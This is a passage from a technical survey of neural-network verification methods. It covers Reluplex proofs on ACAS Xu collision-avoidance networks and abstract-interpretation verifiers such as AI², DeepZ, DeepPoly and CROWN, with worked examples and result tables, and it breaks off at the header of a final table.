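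Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen replaced the table with a network that needed 2.4 MB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), they report that in simulations the network did better than the table on three probability measures, including the risk of a near mid-air collision. But it took 50 times as long to compute an answer. A later design used 45 smaller networks, which together take up less than 3 MB and run faster.

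Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

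Kuper and colleagues note that the developers split the network for hardware reasons, and that the split also made verification easier. In their first experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

The specifications for these networks cover whole classes of situations. In Katz and colleagues' property 3, for example, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" for any such input. Earlier certification methods tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

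### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues first ran Reluplex on eight queries. CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat had each solved at most two of them. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that represents the mode of each ReLU as a variable equal to 0 or 1. Gurobi solved three queries in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that it had avoided splitting into cases on the three it solved but not on the others. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds and the slowest in 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so this experiment did not test how well the solvers could prove that a query had none.

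In the main experiment, Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties, four on most or all of the 45 networks and six on a single network each. The times below are totals for the queries that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
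| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away at a lower speed: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
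| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and timed out on five queries. This took about ten days of computing time, not counting the timeouts. The 41 proofs of property 1 took 394,517 seconds, an average of 2.7 hours per network. They required about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states. The average nesting depth of the splits was at most 69 for every property, so most of the 300 ReLUs needed no split on a given path.

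Reluplex's running time depended strongly on the input set. Property 3 covers a narrow range of distances and directions, and a proof took 11 minutes on average. Property 7 allows any direction, any heading and any distance up to 60,760 feet, and Reluplex could not solve it. Katz and colleagues attribute the failure to both the large input set and the particular network.

The counterexamples to properties 2 and 8 had different explanations. Property 2 failed on 35 of its 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the error was in the specification. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. The verifier confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed,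 and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The proofs also cover only the network's outputs, not whether following its advisories prevents a collision. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at nearly 2,000 feet per second and would cover the remaining distance in less than a second, so a turn of three degrees per second could hardly help. The proof shows only that the network gives a consistent answer there. Proving that the advisories prevent collisions would also require modeling how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

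### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five arbitrary inputs and five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that the advisory stayed the same within a radius of 0.1. At the other two, it proved robustness at 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05.

Larger radii made the proofs much slower. For one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1. In a larger box, more ReLUs can receive either positive or negative inputs, so the bounds show whether a ReLU is active or inactive in fewer cases.

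In a follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a different specification, which allows the scores themselves to change only slightly. They fixed the radius at 0.018 and tried several limits on the change. For one input, Reluplex took 5 seconds to find a violation of a limit of 0.01 and about two hours to find one for 0.02. Proving that the scores always stayed within 0.03 took more than ten hours, or two and a half hours on five machines. Reluplex can stop as soon as it finds a violation, but it has to rule out every case to prove that none exists.

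Katz and colleagues also considered global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs in a region receive similar scores. Reluplex can encode this using two copies of the network, but this doubles the number of ReLUs, and the larger input region makes fewer of them stable. They put the practical limit at a few dozen nodes for global robustness and several hundred for local robustness. The image networks on which others were then searching for adversarial examples were far larger. The ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

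### Marabou and Conv-Reluplex

The group replaced Reluplex with a new program, Marabou, in 2019. Marabou began as a reimplementation of the Reluplex procedure, but the current version by default uses a different one, DeepSoI, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*. DeepSoI tries to reduce the total violation across all the ReLUs to zero, whereas Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time. It splits on the ReLU that appears to affect the total most. Marabou also computes bounds layer by layer through the whole network each time the search reaches a new case. The new version was at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 of 745 test problems, and at least ten times as fast on 263 of those.

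Marabou can also produce a proof that a separate program can check, which addresses the doubts about rounding. The proof is a tree of splits, and each branch ends with a combination of the equations that cannot hold within the bounds. In the case x ≥ 0 of the small network, for example, this is y − x = 0, which cannot hold if y is at least 1.5 and x is at most 1. Wu and colleagues report such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, still on the networks with 300 ReLUs. The trees had more than 1.46 million branch ends. The checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

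Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to extend Reluplex to images in *Conv-Reluplex*, using a convolutional network for MNIST with just over 4,000 ReLUs. The first layers apply small filters across the image to extract features, and the last layers use these features to classify it. Conv-Reluplex runs Reluplex only on the last layers. For one image of a six, it proved that the label stayed the same if each feature changed by at most 0.2. At 0.3, it found a counterexample that the network labelled a five. A second algorithm then works backwards from the altered features to an image by solving linear constraints for the pixel values. If the constraints have no solution, it discards the counterexample.

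The radius in these tests limits changes to features, not pixels. The proof at 0.2 would cover a set of altered images only if someone also showed that none of them changes any feature by more than 0.2, and Xu and colleagues do not show this. Their figure of 4,000 ReLUs is therefore not comparable with the 300 in the ACAS Xu networks, where Reluplex analysed every layer. Xu and colleagues say the method can handle only smaller networks for now, and that networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, have too many ReLUs.

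## AI²: abstract interpretation applied to image classifiers, 2018

In 2017, solvers could prove properties of networks with a few hundred ReLUs. A year later, AI² (Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence) analysed image classifiers with up to 53,000 neurons. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) reached that size by giving up completeness. AI² over-approximates the network's outputs with a simple shape and checks whether the whole shape satisfies the specification.

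### Running a program on sets of values

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) proposed the theory behind AI² as a common framework for program analysis methods that had seemed unrelated. A program normally computes with single values, such as x = 1. An abstract interpretation runs the program on descriptions of sets of values, such as "x is between 0 and 2", and replaces each instruction with a rule that updates the description.

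Engineers had used abstract interpretation on critical software long before anyone tried it on image classifiers. Urban and Miné cite Astrée, which the avionics industry uses to check C code for run-time errors. It combines more than 40 kinds of description and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. Much of the theory deals with approximating the effect of loops in ordinary programs, which may repeat any number of times. Feed-forward networks have no loops, so an analyser needs to work through the layers only once.

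A description of a set is called an abstract element, and the family of available descriptions is the abstract domain. The concretization function γ turns a description d back into the set of points it stands for, so if d is "x is between 0 and 2", then γ(d) is the interval [0, 2]. For one layer of a network, let T(S) be the exact set of outputs that the layer produces from a set of inputs S, and let T# be the rule that updates descriptions. The rule is sound if, for every d in the domain,

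T(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(T#(d)).

The left side is the set of outputs the layer produces from the points that d describes. The right side is the set of points that the new description represents. It must contain all of those outputs, and it may also contain points that the layer can never produce.

If the rule for each layer is sound, the analysis of the whole network is sound too. The first layer's rule gives a description that covers every output of that layer. The second layer's rule is sound for any description, so its result covers everything the second layer can compute from those outputs. The same argument applies to each later layer. Gehr and colleagues therefore needed only one soundness proof for each type of operation, not one for each network.

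In their 2025 survey, Singh and colleagues point out that combining two rules can lose precision even when each rule gives the tightest description the domain allows. The first rule's output may include points that no real input produces. The second rule is applied to those points too, so the excess can grow from layer to layer.

### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest domain is the box, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. It computes the bounds for an affine layer (weights and constants, without the ReLU) with the same interval calculation that Reluplex uses to tighten its bounds.

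Gehr and colleagues illustrate the domains with four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them has x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. If a layer computes y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂, the four points give y₁ values of −1, 1, −1 and 2. The box rule gives y₁ a lower bound of 2·0 − 3 = −3 and an upper bound of 2·2 − 1 = 3. The −3 comes from the point (0, 3), which is in the box but not among the four. Boxes therefore can't prove a specification that requires y₁ to be at least −2, even though all four points satisfy it.

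A box can't record that two values tend to rise and fall together, whereas a zonotope can. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of error terms e₁, e₂ and so on. Each error term can take any value in [−1, 1], and several neurons can share it. For the four points, Gehr and colleagues use

x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
x₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃.

Both values contain e₁ with a positive coefficient, so the zonotope excludes points where x₁ is as small as possible and x₂ as large as possible. It contains seven points with whole-number coordinates, compared with nine in the box.

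The affine rule for zonotopes is ordinary algebra. Substituting the two expressions into 2x₁ − x₂ gives

y₁ = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃.

The range of such an expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, here 0 ± 2, so y₁ is at least −2 and the property holds. This calculation is exact because an affine layer maps one zonotope exactly onto another. Imprecision in a zonotope analysis therefore comes only from the nonlinear functions and, sometimes, from the initial shape. For local robustness, the initial shape is also exact, because the box of radius ε around an image is itself a zonotope in which pixel j has the value x₀ⱼ + ε·eⱼ and each pixel has its own error term.

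General polyhedra, which allow any set of linear constraints, are tighter still. The polyhedron that Gehr and colleagues draw around the four points contains only five whole-number points. But analysis with polyhedra took several days on their smallest networks, so they left it out of the results.

### Splitting and joining

To handle a ReLU, AI² splits the current shape into a part where the ReLU's input is at least zero and a part where it is negative, using an operation called the meet. It leaves the first part unchanged and sets the value to zero in the second. It then replaces the two results with a single shape that contains both, using an operation called the join.

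Both operations can add points. The next step in the example is a ReLU on y₁ = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃. The part of the zonotope with y₁ ≥ 0 is not itself a zonotope, so AI² encloses it in one by restricting e₂ to [0, 1]. This still allows y₁ = −1, when e₁ = −1, e₂ = 0 and e₃ = 1. The negative case, with y₁ set to zero, lies inside the zonotope for the positive case, so the join adds no more points. The final zonotope therefore includes negative values of y₁, although a ReLU can't output a negative number. As Gehr and colleagues note, AI² can't prove y₁ ≥ 0 here.

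It can still prove the desired property, that class 2 always scores at least as high as class 1. Subtracting the scores gives y₂ − y₁ = 2 − e₂ + e₃, which is at least 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

The join makes the method fast. For a network with n ReLUs, a solver may have to track up to 2ⁿ cases, but AI² merges the two cases of each ReLU before moving to the next, so it needs only n splits and carries a single shape forward.

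The same two operations handle max-pooling, a layer common in image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small block of neurons. A two-by-two block has four cases, one for each neuron that could hold the largest value. AI² cuts the shape into these cases, keeps the largest value in each and joins the four results. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, need no new rule because they are equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix in which the filter's weights repeat, then applying a ReLU. Reluplex did not support convolutional networks at the time.

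AI² can also postpone some of the joins by keeping a set of up to N zonotopes, where N is fixed. Each ReLU then splits every zonotope in the set. When there are more than N, AI² joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until N remain. With N = 1 this is the ordinary zonotope analysis, and with no limit it would keep all the cases separate, as a solver does in the worst case. The running time grows only polynomially with N, so a user can gain some precision by raising N and accepting a longer run.

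### A rule with two parallel lines

AI²'s treatment of ReLUs works with any domain that has a meet and a join. But Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, describe it as slow and imprecise, mainly because joining zonotopes takes a lot of computation. Their system, DeepZ, replaces this general method with a formula designed for zonotopes and ReLUs.

Suppose the input x of an unstable ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u. DeepZ encloses the bent line of the ReLU's graph between two parallel straight lines and chooses the slope λ that makes the area between them smallest. For slopes from 0 to u/(u − l), the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ rises. For steeper slopes, up to 1, it is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows. The smallest area is therefore at λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is then y = λx and the upper line is y = λ(x − l), and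 a new error term describes where the output lies between them:

y = λx + μ + μ·e_new, where μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

Stable ReLUs need no approximation.

A slope of zero would give the box rule, with the output anywhere between 0 and u. For an input in [−1, 1], the area is 2 with the box rule and 1 with the best slope. The output also still depends on x through the term λx, which the box rule drops. For later layers, this matters more than the smaller area.

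The formula needs no join, and DeepZ can apply it to all the neurons of a layer in parallel. Its running time is linear in the number of error terms. Each unstable ReLU adds one, so the analysis takes longer at larger radii, where more ReLUs are unstable. Singh and colleagues also derived rules for the sigmoid and tanh functions, which AI² did not cover.

The comparison used a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units and ℓ∞ balls with radii from 0.005 to 0.03. AI² was slower than DeepZ and proved markedly fewer properties. DeepZ proved as many as Fast-Lin, another 2018 verifier based on linear bounds, and was up to 2.5 times as fast. DeepPoly, the next system from the same group, no longer requires the two lines that bound each ReLU to be parallel.

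### The example network

The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the difference between the domains. The property to verify is again that f(x) is at most 1.5 for all x in [−1, 1].

With boxes, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the answer is "unknown". The sum could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1, which is impossible, but boxes do not record the relation between x and −x that rules this out.

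For the zonotope analysis, write x = e₁. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, and the parallel-line rule gives

ReLU(x) = 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂
ReLU(−x) = −0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃.

The two e₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving f(x) = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. This lies in [0, 1], so the property holds. The range is exact, although the bound on each ReLU is not.

AI²'s method also gives the exact range if it can keep two zonotopes. The first ReLU splits the inputs at zero. The network outputs x on one piece and −x on the other, and neither exceeds 1. Reluplex's proof has to cover the same two cases.

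Zonotopes are not always better than boxes, however. Shorten the input set to [−1, 0.5], where the true range of f is still [0, 1]. The first ReLU now has λ = 1/3 and the second has λ = 2/3, with μ = 1/6 for both:

ReLU(x) = x/3 + 1/6 + e₂/6
ReLU(−x) = −2x/3 + 1/6 + e₃/6.

The sum is −x/3 + 1/3 + e₂/6 + e₃/6. The slopes differ, so x no longer cancels completely. The lowest value is −1/6, at x = 0.5.

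| Input set | True range | Boxes | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| [−1, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−1/6, 1] |

Unlike boxes, zonotopes can prove that f(x) is at most 1.2 on the shorter interval. But only boxes can prove that f(x) is never negative, because the lower of the zonotope's two parallel lines runs below zero for negative inputs. Singh and colleagues (2025) confirm that the parallel-line rule is in theory no more precise than the box rule, but report that it gives better results in practice. An unstable ReLU also has no best zonotope rule, since the overlap of two zonotopes isn't always a zonotope. A verifier can run both analyses and keep the tighter bound on each side, which gives exactly [0, 1] here.

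### What AI² proved

Gehr and colleagues tested AI² on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using input sets that describe brightening, rather than the ℓ∞ balls that later became standard. Any pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may increase to any value up to 1, independently of the others, and all other pixels stay fixed. For an image of an eight at δ = 0.085, this affects 84 of the 784 pixels. The resulting set contains more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images with 64-bit numbers, but it is far smaller than an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.085, in which all the pixels can change in both directions. The results therefore cannot be compared with certified accuracy at the usual radii.

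The AI² evaluation used ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 properties for each network. The convolutional networks had four convolutional, two max-pooling and three fully connected layers. Each analysis took at most a minute and a half on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the larger CIFAR-10 network. On both, AI² proved every property at δ = 0.001 and at least one at δ = 0.085.

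The choice of domain greatly affected the MNIST results. On the convolutional network, AI² proved none of the properties with boxes at δ = 0.025 or above, but proved 80% of them with zonotopes at 0.025 and at 0.045. The gap was narrower on CIFAR-10, where both domains proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ. The fully connected networks had between 60 and 1,800 neurons, and the largest had nine layers of 200.

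| Images | Proved with boxes | Proved with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

Sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved more properties than a single zonotope, though it is unclear how many more. Gehr and colleagues report a total of 45 properties proved for the MNIST network, two more than with a single zonotope. But they also write that the sets proved more properties at each of four values of δ, which would make the total at least 47. With either total, switching from boxes to zonotopes gained far more than increasing the number of zonotopes from one to 64.

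The AI² paper also compares the method with Reluplex on the fully connected MNIST networks, giving Reluplex one hour per property. On networks of up to 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within minutes and proved about as many properties as AI², apart from some on which it crashed. It had needed hours for some proofs on the ACAS Xu networks, which are half that size. It was probably faster here because the brightening sets leave most ReLUs stable. On larger networks, Reluplex quickly fell behind. It proved 3 properties on the network with six layers of 200 neurons, against 57 for AI² with sets of 64 zonotopes, and none on the network with nine layers, against 45. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI² had proved within minutes.

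### The price of "unknown"

The comparison counts only proofs, which favours AI². On the largest network, Reluplex disproved some properties and returned counterexamples that a user could check. AI² can't do this, so it returns "unknown" both for false properties and for true ones that its shapes were too loose to prove.

With a single zonotope, AI² left 17 of the 60 properties on that network undecided. Reluplex found counterexamples to some properties, but these don't show how many of the 17 were false. AI² also proved a smaller share of properties as δ grew. Gehr and colleagues consider this natural, since a larger set is more likely to contain an adversarial example. But a larger set also makes more ReLUs unstable and the shapes looser, so AI² would prove less even on a perfectly robust network.

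Users of Astrée face the same problem when it raises an alarm, which they have to check by other means. For a neural network, the check could use an attack, which may find a counterexample, or a slower verifier, which may find a proof. A recent variant, *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026), tracks how likely different values are, but it describes average behaviour and loses the worst-case guarantee.

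### Defended networks are easier to verify

Gehr and colleagues also used AI² to compare defences against adversarial examples. They retrained the MNIST convolutional network in three ways. The first, GSS, adds a penalty based on the fast gradient sign attack to the training loss. The second, Ensemble, also includes attacks on other networks. The third is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which uses projected gradient descent.

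For this test, the input set was a line segment starting at the image and running in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack up to a distance δ. On 20 random images, the test measured the largest δ at which AI² could still prove that the label stayed the same along the whole segment.

| Training | Average δ proved |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| Adversarial training | 0.209 |

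Adversarial training ranked first on all 20 images, and its average was eight times that of the undefended network. At a strength of 0.3, the attack made the undefended network classify one image of a zero as a nine. AI² proved that the attack on this image fails against the adversarially trained network at every strength from 0 to 0.3.

These proofs cover one attack, not every change of that size. A line has one degree of freedom, compared with 784 for a box around an MNIST image, and far fewer ReLUs change mode along it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the measurements of Melis and colleagues, whose verifier proved almost nothing about adversarially trained networks on full boxes of radius 0.1. The averages also don't show whether the network became more robust along the line or easier to analyze with zonotopes.

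DeepZ gave similar results on full boxes, at least for small radii. Singh and colleagues proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04 on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units. Adversarial training made little difference on fully connected CIFAR-10 networks.

Singh and colleagues' largest networks were trained with DiffAI, a method that itself uses abstract interpretation. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties on a DiffAI-trained MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, taking 133 seconds on average. On a smaller one, with 34,688 hidden units, it proved 97% at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden units, it proved 50% at ε = 0.006, a radius slightly smaller than the usual 2/255. Singh and colleagues report no results for undefended versions of these large networks, so the percentages reflect the training as well as the verifier.

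## DeepPoly and CROWN: tighter linear bounds, 2018 to 2021

DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The verifiers CROWN (late 2018) and DeepPoly (January 2019) let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Both start from a shape that Ehlers had used in a solver in 2017.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose the input x of an unstable ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u. The ReLU's graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Because it only bends upwards, a straight line between its two ends never passes below it. This line has slope u/(u − l) and reaches zero at x = l, so the output y satisfies

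y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The lower bounds are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Together with the upper bound, they form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph, so no smaller convex shape contains the graph. The triangle's area is −lu/2, half the area between DeepZ's best pair of parallel lines.

Ehlers put one such triangle for every ReLU into a linear program. Interval arithmetic supplies the first values of l and u. The program then minimises and maximises each neuron's value in turn to get tighter bounds, which narrow the triangles, and this step can be repeated. A SAT solver guesses the modes of the ReLUs, and before each guess the linear program checks whether the modes chosen so far are still possible. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* notes that this relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex. The triangle came from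 work on solvers, though it was later used most in abstract interpretation.

The drawback is that tightening every bound requires solving two linear programs per neuron, which is 177,000 per image for a network with 88,500 neurons.

### Substituting bounds backwards

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, avoided linear programs. Their system, DeepPoly, stores a lower and an upper numeric bound for each neuron, along with a lower and an upper linear expression in terms of earlier neurons. For an affine layer, both expressions are the weighted sum that the layer computes. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the top side of the triangle. The lower one is y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines.

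DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines for each ReLU, alongside one upper line, so that each bound remains a single expression. To bound a later neuron, it replaces earlier neurons with their bounds. If a sum contained p ReLU outputs with positive weights and each had two lower lines, there would be 2ᵖ ways to combine them, and the number would grow again at every layer.

The replacement, called backsubstitution, starts from the neuron to be bounded. For a lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower expression and each that has a negative coefficient with its upper expression. It collects the terms and repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Then it inserts the smallest or largest permitted value of each input, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

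Part of Singh and colleagues' own example shows the benefit. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and a neuron computes

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2, so its output is at most 2, and interval arithmetic gives g ≤ 4. The two upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and gives g ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The true maximum is 2.

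The same cancellation helps when comparing classes. In the full example, the first class scores at least 1 and the second at most 2, so these bounds don't determine which score is higher. DeepPoly therefore adds a neuron that computes the first score minus the second and substitutes backwards from there. This shows that the difference is at least 1, which proves the property.

### The same method from machine learning

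Machine learning researchers Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN extends Fast-Lin by removing the requirement that the upper and lower lines be parallel. The paper describes the method as a formula for the network's output bounds, derived by unwrapping the activation functions from the last layer back to the first. Singh and colleagues, who worked in programming languages, defined DeepPoly as an abstract domain and proved the rule for each operation sound.

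DeepPoly and CROWN have almost identical ReLU rules. CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepPoly and a lower line y ≥ ax, where a can be anything from 0 to 1. It sets a to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, so it differs from DeepPoly only when u and −l are equal. For m layers of n neurons, the running time of both methods grows as m²n³, because the substitution for each neuron goes all the way back to the input. DeepPoly's experiments compare it with Fast-Lin but not with CROWN. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) described DeepPoly and CROWN as cases of one general method in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

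Zhang and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius that CROWN could certify. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the average ℓ∞ radius was 0.00169, 26% larger than with Fast-Lin. CROWN took 17 seconds per image on one processor core, about twice as long as Fast-Lin. Each proof ruled out only one wrong class, chosen at random. The average radius was also less than half of one brightness step, far smaller than the radii usually used.

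### When the smallest area is the wrong choice

Choosing the lower line by area treats each ReLU separately, and this can make the final bound worse. Take the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 0.5], where the true range is [0, 1]. The first ReLU has l = −1 and u = 0.5, so DeepPoly chooses the lower line 0. The second has l = −0.5 and u = 1, so it chooses the lower line −x. The bounds are

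0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/3
−x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − 2x)/3.

The upper lines add up to (2 − x)/3, which is at most 1, the exact maximum. But the lower lines add up to −x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 0.5. If both lower lines had slope zero, the lower bound would be 0, the exact minimum.

| Method | Bounds on f over [−1, 0.5] |
|---|---|
| Boxes | [0, 1.5] |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | [−1/6, 1] |
| DeepPoly | [−0.5, 1] |
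| DeepPoly's upper lines, lower slopes of zero | [0, 1] |

DeepPoly gives a worse lower bound here than DeepZ, although it encloses each ReLU in a smaller area (0.375 instead of 0.5).

α-CROWN, a later extension of CROWN, chooses the slopes by their effect on the final bound instead. Call the two lower slopes a₁ and a₂. The lower lines are then a₁x and −a₂x, so f(x) ≥ (a₁ − a₂)x. DeepPoly's choice is a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, for which the worst input is x = 0.5 and the bound is 0.5(a₁ − a₂) = −0.5. Its gradient is 0.5 for a₁ and −0.5 for a₂, so raising a₁ and lowering a₂ both help. A gradient step of size 0.5 moves the slopes to 0.25 and 0.75 and the bound to −0.25. A second step makes both slopes 0.5, and the bound reaches the true value of 0.

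In a real network, α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the unstable ReLUs together and keeps each slope between 0 and 1. Every slope in that range gives a valid lower line, so the user can stop after any number of steps and still have a sound bound. α-CROWN takes longer than CROWN because each step requires another pass through the network, but it still needs no linear programming solver. β-CROWN later combined this optimisation with branch and bound.

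### What DeepPoly proved

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that the network misclassified. The table compares the share of the remaining images that DeepZ and DeepPoly proved robust.

| Network | Hidden units | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | standard | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
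| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | standard | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | adversarial | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | adversarial | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
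| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | DiffAI | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly did far better on the fully connected networks and was also faster, by up to four times on the MNIST network with 1,810 units. Tighter bounds have a cumulative effect because they show more ReLUs to be stable. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs on two MNIST networks, and DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ at every radius.

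DeepPoly's gains were much smaller on the convolutional networks, and it took longer than DeepZ. It needed 50 to 88 seconds per image on the MNIST network with 34,688 units, compared with 5 to 17 for DeepZ. On the largest network it took 400 seconds to DeepZ's 133, and on the CIFAR-10 network about 330 to DeepZ's 46. Singh and colleagues explain that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, which zonotopes exploit better. In their figures, DeepZ proved one percentage point more at ε = 0.2 and was slightly ahead on a smaller DiffAI network at radii up to 0.1, although they write that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors.

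As in the DeepZ experiments, all the networks with more than 30,000 hidden units had been trained with DiffAI. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, which had 610 to 7,178 units, DeepPoly proved between 53% and 84% of the properties, but only for perturbations of up to ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step in pixel brightness.

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove a network robust to rotation, which they describe as a first. For one image of a three, the label stayed the same when each pixel changed by up to 0.001 and the image was then rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was too loose, so they divided the range into 220 pieces of half a degree and verified each. The proof took about eight minutes.

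### The convex relaxation barrier

DeepPoly and CROWN each drop one side of the triangle. Salman and colleagues measured how much a verifier could gain by using every triangle in full. Their strongest version, LP-ALL, solves linear programs to bound every hidden neuron and then the final scores. No verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way, including DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN, can produce tighter bounds. Salman and colleagues also proved that switching to the dual of the linear program, as some training methods do, does not change this limit.

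The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processors and used more than 22 years of processor time. Salman and colleagues compared LP-ALL with a fast method based on substitution and with an integer programming solver that treats ReLUs exactly, which they limited to an hour per problem. The table shows certified accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each.

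| Training | ε | Fast method | LP-ALL | Exact solver | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
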